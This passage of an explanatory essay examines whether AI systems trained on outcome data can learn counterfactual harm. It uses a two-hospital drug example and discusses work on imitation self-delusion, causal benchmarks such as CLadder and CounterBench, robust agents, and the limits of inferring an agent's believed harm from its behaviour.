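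The expert knew where the prize was, so the expert's choice was evidence of its location. A model that doesn't know the location makes an error if it treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion, and they remove it by treating the model's past actions as interventions, which carry no information about what came before them.

Another simulation used a bandit problem with five options. The best option pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model picks option 3 and loses. If it treats the pick as an expert's, the pick raises the odds that option 3 is best, compared with any other option, by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. The loss lowers them by a factor of 3. The odds therefore double, and the probability that option 3 is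 best rises from 20% to 33%. If the model treats the pick as an intervention, only the loss counts as evidence, and the probability falls to about 8%.

This explains one of the printed runs, in which the model picked option 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although option 1 was the best. The model settled mainly on a wrong option in two of the three runs in which it treated actions as evidence, but ended up mostly choosing the best one in all three runs in which it treated them as interventions. Three runs of each kind only illustrate the difference, but the calculation shows why it arises.

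The error is small if the model can observe most of what the expert knew. When it can't, Ortega and colleagues propose training with a live expert who shows what they would have done in each situation the model reaches. They argue that recordings alone are generally not enough, because the expert's choices may depend on factors nobody recorded.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) later tested another remedy, further training on the model's own attempts. The model had first learned from recordings of experts who knew the code to a padlock. It didn't know the code, but it entered one and continued as if the padlock had opened. The further training reduced this error, presumably because the model's attempts showed what happens when someone guesses.

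### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Records may include experiments that other people ran, not only observational data. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a system can learn from records of experiments how to run its own.

In one experiment, an agent imitated recordings of an expert working with five variables, whose causal links changed from one episode to the next. The expert first changed each variable to see what it affected, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The fourth variable never influenced the fifth in the recordings but did in the tests, so the agent had to discover this link by experimenting. It earned close to the highest possible reward, and its choices were closer to the best strategy than to strategies based on correlations.

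In a harder version with ten variables, the agent saw which five mattered and learned to experiment on only those, even in combinations absent from the recordings. A language model managed a similar task after four examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

These results show that passive training doesn't rule out causal learning, as long as the system can act after training. They don't show that such learning is easy in realistic settings, because the causal structures tested were small and contained no loops. Lampinen and colleagues also stress that hidden common causes remain a challenge for any learner.

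The theorem also applies to systems that run experiments, because randomised trials at the two hospitals in the earlier example would give the same results.

### The two mechanisms compared

A single system can suffer from both problems, and a randomised trial that fixes the first can leave the second in place.

| | Mistaking a correlation for an effect | Harm that outcome data cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
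| Data available | Observational data, often with no record of why people chose each action | Any amount of outcome data from the new environment, including randomised trials |
| What goes wrong | The model's estimate of what an action does is wrong, or it predicts outcomes under the old treatment policy and people use it to choose a new one | The estimates of average effects are right, but the score doesn't depend on which individuals would have done better under the default action |
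| What data would fix it | A randomised trial of the action, or records that include every common cause and enough cases of each action | Information about individuals' outcomes under both actions, such as a recorded trait that settles what would happen under the default, or a justified causal model |
| How it would show | Average outcomes are worse than under an available alternative, which a trial can detect even if the model's accuracy holds up | It may not show at all, because survival rates can be identical whether or not the chosen action is the more harmful one |

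## Whether language models escape the argument

Language models can discuss what would have happened to a patient who had not taken a drug, but this ability doesn't necessarily exempt them from the theorem. "Lacks counterfactual reasoning" can mean that the training objective considers only what actually happened, that the trained model can't answer counterfactual questions, or that it doesn't act on its answers. A model might explain correctly that a drug kills robust patients and still recommend it, because training rewarded that recommendation.

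### Judges that imagine counterfactuals

Developers often train a language model to maximise the score from a reward model, which has learned from people's ratings of earlier replies. The ratings can instead come from an AI judge, a language model that rates replies by written instructions. Richens and colleagues count user feedback and learned reward models as factual objectives. The argument below about AI judges is an inference from their definitions, not a theorem of theirs.

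Suppose a judge at the first hospital reads each patient's history, treatment and outcome, and works out how likely the patient was to survive untreated before scoring the case. It has a correct account of both drugs and uses a harm aversion of 1. It gives a score of 1 to a patient who survives, 0 to one who dies on treatment 1, and −0.5 to one who dies on treatment 2, because half of the patients who die on treatment 2 would have lived without it.

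The engineers in the earlier example set these same scores by hand, and the scores fail in the same way at the second hospital, by favouring the drug that kills robust patients there. The amount of counterfactual reasoning that went into a score makes no difference once the score is a fixed function of context, action and outcome.

The right scores at the second hospital would be −1 for a death on treatment 1 and zero for a death on treatment 2, giving averages of 0.6 and 0.8. The judge avoids the theorem's conclusion only if it adjusts its scores using correct knowledge of how the drugs work in the new environment, and outcome data can't supply that knowledge.

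Language models could get such knowledge by reading about how drugs work. For example, a judge might read a laboratory report that the second hospital's supply of treatment 1 contains a substance lethal to robust patients. But formally the report is part of the context, so the theorem applies again, and some further shift would make the report false without changing its text. Reading therefore protects patients only from changes that someone has described accurately.

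Many chatbot ratings don't involve outcomes. A rater who compares two pieces of medical advice usually doesn't know what happened to anyone who followed them. The score then depends only on the context and the action, so it is still factual. Retraining on such ratings in a new environment would make no difference unless the raters knew that the environment had changed.

The theorem concerns policies that maximise the score, and a deployed language model may score far below the maximum. It may also be used in a new hospital without retraining there. Its choices then depend partly on what it can infer from the information it has, so its ability to answer counterfactual questions matters.

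### High scores that may not show causal reasoning

A common test of this ability is CLadder, a program that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. It generates a causal model, turns it into a yes-or-no question in words, and computes the correct answer. The questions cover all three of Pearl's levels. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites CLadder as evidence that even frontier models make systematic errors about interventions and counterfactuals, but that result comes from 2023 models.

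In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used the program to generate 9,866 new questions and compared models by release date. Early models scored slightly above chance. Current reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, regularly score above 90%.

Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning. For instance, many of the questions about average treatment effects give the probability of an outcome without the treatment, then the probability with it, and ask whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. Comparing those two numbers almost always gives the right answer, even in questions with as many as seven probabilities. A random forest, a much simpler model that combines many decision trees, reached 87% using only superficial features of the text.

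Four openly available models that had probably never seen CLadder questions scored between 52% and 64%. After training on 2,000 examples, all four scored above 80%, and after 16,000, all scored above 94%. The small models improved at about the same rate as the large ones, which suggests the models were learning simple patterns.

In another test, Clarke and colleagues deleted the causal graph and the background from the questions. Formal causal reasoning needs this information, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points across five frontier models. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely learned patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data.

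The deletion test shows that a high score on CLadder is weak evidence of causal reasoning. It doesn't prove that the models can't reason causally, because someone who understood causation perfectly but didn't have the graph might also compare the two numbers, and would usually be right.

CounterBench, a set of formal counterfactual questions in a similar style, gives more direct evidence of a problem. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) reports that language models performed close to chance on the benchmark when it came out in 2025. Clarke and colleagues found that models with high accuracy on CLadder do no better than chance on CounterBench. A chance score on yes-or-no questions shows that something is going wrong, but not which step fails.

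Both tests also fail to check whether a model can recognise when the evidence is too weak for a causal conclusion, a judgment that matters a great deal for harm. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that CLadder doesn't test this because it supplies all the information needed for the answer. If a question gives the traits and equations for treatment 2, the harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If it gives only the survival rates of 50% and 80%, the right answer is that the harm could be anything from 0 to 0.2. A model that answered 0.1 would be guessing, even though 0.1 is correct at the first hospital.

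### Unfamiliar premises

A model that has only memorised how the world works should do badly when a question doesn't match the real world. Jin and colleagues tested this by replacing the nouns in CLadder questions with nonsense words, and performance barely changed. But a model that used the shortcut of comparing two numbers would also do about as well with nonsense words.

In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) wrote 220 questions about science, history and society that have no single correct answer, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. The score is the average of two measures. One is the share of an answer's causal steps that its text clearly supports, and the other is how well the answer meets a list of requirements, including staying faithful to the premise.

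The table gives the scores of the six models tested. The last two columns cover only weak answers, those with a score below 60.

| Model | Overall score | Weak answers that strayed from the premise | Weak answers with gaps in the causal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 | 14.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 | 30.3% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 56.3 | 38.8% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1 | 35.5% | 70.3% |
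| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 | 38.8% | 59.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 | 38.6% | 66.5% |

Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models often relied on real-world facts when a premise contradicted them. Judging by the table, models still do this, but they leave out causal steps more often. GPT-5.5 departed from the premise in about one in seven of its weak answers, and the other models did so in roughly a third of theirs.

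These scores warrant some caution. GPT-5.4 assigned them, and its developer also made the top-scoring model. The overall scores correlated fairly well with human judgments, at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human judges. The measure of causal steps checks whether an answer's text supports them, not whether they are true. As of October 2026, the six models are no longer the newest.

Measuring harm requires comparing the same individual under both actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that two plausible simulations under two actions are not a counterfactual comparison if the hidden background factors differ between them. For example, a language model could write one story about a patient who takes treatment 2 and dies, and another about a patient who goes without it and lives. If the first patient is not robust and the second is, the stories are about different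 people, and comparing them does not measure harm. A model has to infer the patient's hidden traits from what actually happened, then keep them fixed while it changes the treatment.

### What robust behaviour proves about an agent's knowledge

We can also try to infer what a system knows from how well it adapts, instead of asking it questions. *Robust agents learn causal world models*, by Richens and Tom Everitt, does this for an agent with low regret across many distribution shifts. The proof recovers an approximate causal model from the agent's choices, so the agent must have learned one.

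For example, suppose an agent has to guess whether a patient has a disease, without examining the patient, and earns a point for a correct guess. We tell the agent that somebody has infected a random share q of all patients. If the disease was rare to begin with, a good agent guesses "healthy" when q is small and switches to "infected" when the overall probability of infection passes one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, its choices imply a natural infection rate of 20%, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

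To find causal links, we can fix another variable, such as the patients' diet, and check whether the switching point moves. The proof extends this method to every variable that affects the agent's utility. When the agent's regret is small, meaning its choices are only slightly worse than the best ones, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret.

The result is a causal Bayesian network, which records the direct causes of each variable and its probabilities given those causes. This is enough to predict the effects of interventions, but the network has probabilities in place of a structural causal model's equations and noise. If each hospital's network contains only treatment and survival, the two networks have the same survival rates, so they are identical even though a different drug does the harm in each hospital.

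The paper nevertheless claims that sufficiently capable agents must have learned a causal model that can support formal definitions of concepts such as harm. For counterfactual harm, this is true only if the variables in the network determine each person's outcome. If the network includes robustness, resistance and allergy, these traits and the treatment determine who survives, so the network also determines the harm. If survival still depends partly on chance, the network can leave the harm undetermined.

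Low regret also doesn't mean low harm, because regret counts only lost utility. An agent that gives treatment 1 at both hospitals has no regret at either, since no other choice saves more than 80% of patients. Only a further change, such as the switch to robust patients described earlier, would force it to learn the difference.

The proof has limits that matter for language models. It applies only to agents that choose well after changes to any variable in the environment, when they know what has changed but can't retrain. It also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis but not the choice of a treatment. According to the paper, the result should extend to choices that do affect the environment. The proof doesn't establish that any training method produces agents this robust. If the training data don't determine the causal model, an agent can't learn the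 model from them.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) adds that different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge. An agent that plans only one step ahead can choose perfectly without learning how likely its actions are to change the state of the world. Success at short tasks is therefore poor evidence that a system has the knowledge needed to avoid harm.

### What behaviour reveals about believed harm

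An observer may also want to know whether a system's own model of the world implies that its actions are harmful. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies how much of this an observer can infer from the system's decisions and their results. The paper represents the system as if it maximised expected utility under an internal structural causal model, but makes no claim about how the system actually works inside. A "belief" is any probability that follows from this model.

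They call a system grounded if its internal model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision in the training environment. Even a grounded system can be unpredictable in other environments. In one of their examples, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. In the new environment, patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. The table gives the success rates under two internal models that both fit the training data exactly.

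| Environment | Internal model | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | either | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed | first | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed | second | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model would choose treatment B in the new environment, and one with the second would choose treatment A. We couldn't predict which by observing the system during training, however long we observed it. Observing the system in several environments can narrow the possibilities if the system is grounded in all of them. But if its input specifies only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, an observer can't rule out any decision.

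To study harm, Bellot and colleagues define the counterfactual harm gap of a decision d, compared with a baseline d₀ in context c, as

Ω(d, d₀, c) = E[max{0, Y(d₀) − Y(d)} | c]

where Y is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, and the average uses the system's internal model. The gap is therefore the probability, according to that model, that a person would do well under the baseline and badly under the decision.

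Their Theorem 6 is supposed to give the range of possible values, but the version from June 2025 prints the limits for a different event. Write s for the success rate under the decision and s₀ for the rate under the baseline. The printed range is

max{0, s + s₀ − 1} ≤ Ω ≤ min{s, s₀}

For each of the two drugs, s is 0.8 and s₀ is 0.5, so the formula puts the harm between 0.3 and 0.5. But the harm can't exceed 0.2, because only 20% of patients die on each drug. The formula actually bounds the probability that a person would do well under both options. The paper's own definition of the gap gives the same bounds that a trial puts on the true harm, which are 0 and 0.2 for both drugs.

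Observing every decision a grounded system makes, and every outcome, therefore reveals no more about the harm in its internal model than a trial reveals about the harm in the world. A system that gives treatment 1 might model the drug as harming nobody, or as killing a fifth of patients who would have lived. It would make the same decisions either way, because it maximises expected utility.

If we knew that a system penalised harm, we could learn a little more from its choices. If it always chose treatment 1 when the survival rates were tied, we could infer that treatment 1 was not the more harmful drug according to its internal model. We would still not know how harmful either drug was according to the model, or whether the model was right.

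### Whether a model acts on its answers

Suppose engineers retrain a language model at the second hospital using the scores from the first. The model has read a correct account of the drugs and can explain that treatment 1 kills robust patients there. But the scores still favour treatment 1, so if training succeeds in maximising them, the model will give treatment 1 anyway.

Without retraining, the choice depends more on the model's instructions and on tendencies from earlier training. A developer could make the preference explicit by telling the model to consider what would have happened to the patient anyway, but the model would still need accurate information about the drugs.

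CLadder, CounterBench and WhatIfBench (the test by Wang and colleagues) score a model's answers, not its actions. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* notes that CLadder also doesn't test whether a model's behaviour changes when the same problem appears in a different setting. Researchers could use the two hospitals to test actions by having a language-model agent prescribe drugs with invented names to simulated patients, and varying what the agent reads.

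| Information the agent reads | Harm-averse choice at the first hospital | Harm-averse choice at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rates only | no basis for preferring either drug | no basis for preferring either drug |
| Survival rates and a correct account of how the drugs work | treatment 1 | treatment 2 |

Researchers would mainly need to check whether the agent changes drugs when only the account changes. They would need to swap the names and the order of the drugs, because an agent that always picked the first option would look harm-averse at one of the hospitals. They should also ask some agents which drug does more harm and have others only prescribe, since the question might prompt an agent to think about harm.

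The researchers could then set up a case where avoiding harm means more patients die. Suppose treatment 2 at the first hospital saved 85% of patients instead of 80%, but still killed ten robust patients in every hundred. An agent that maximised harm-penalised utility would keep giving treatment 1 only if its harm aversion were above 0.5. Varying treatment 2's survival rate would show how many extra deaths the agent accepts to avoid causing harm.

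To test what the theorem implies about training, researchers could train the agent on the first hospital's scores and then retrain it at the second, while still giving it the correct account. They would then ask the agent which drug is more harmful and compare its answer with what it prescribes. If it said treatment 1 was more harmful but kept prescribing it, the problem would be the objective, not the agent's ability to reason about counterfactuals.
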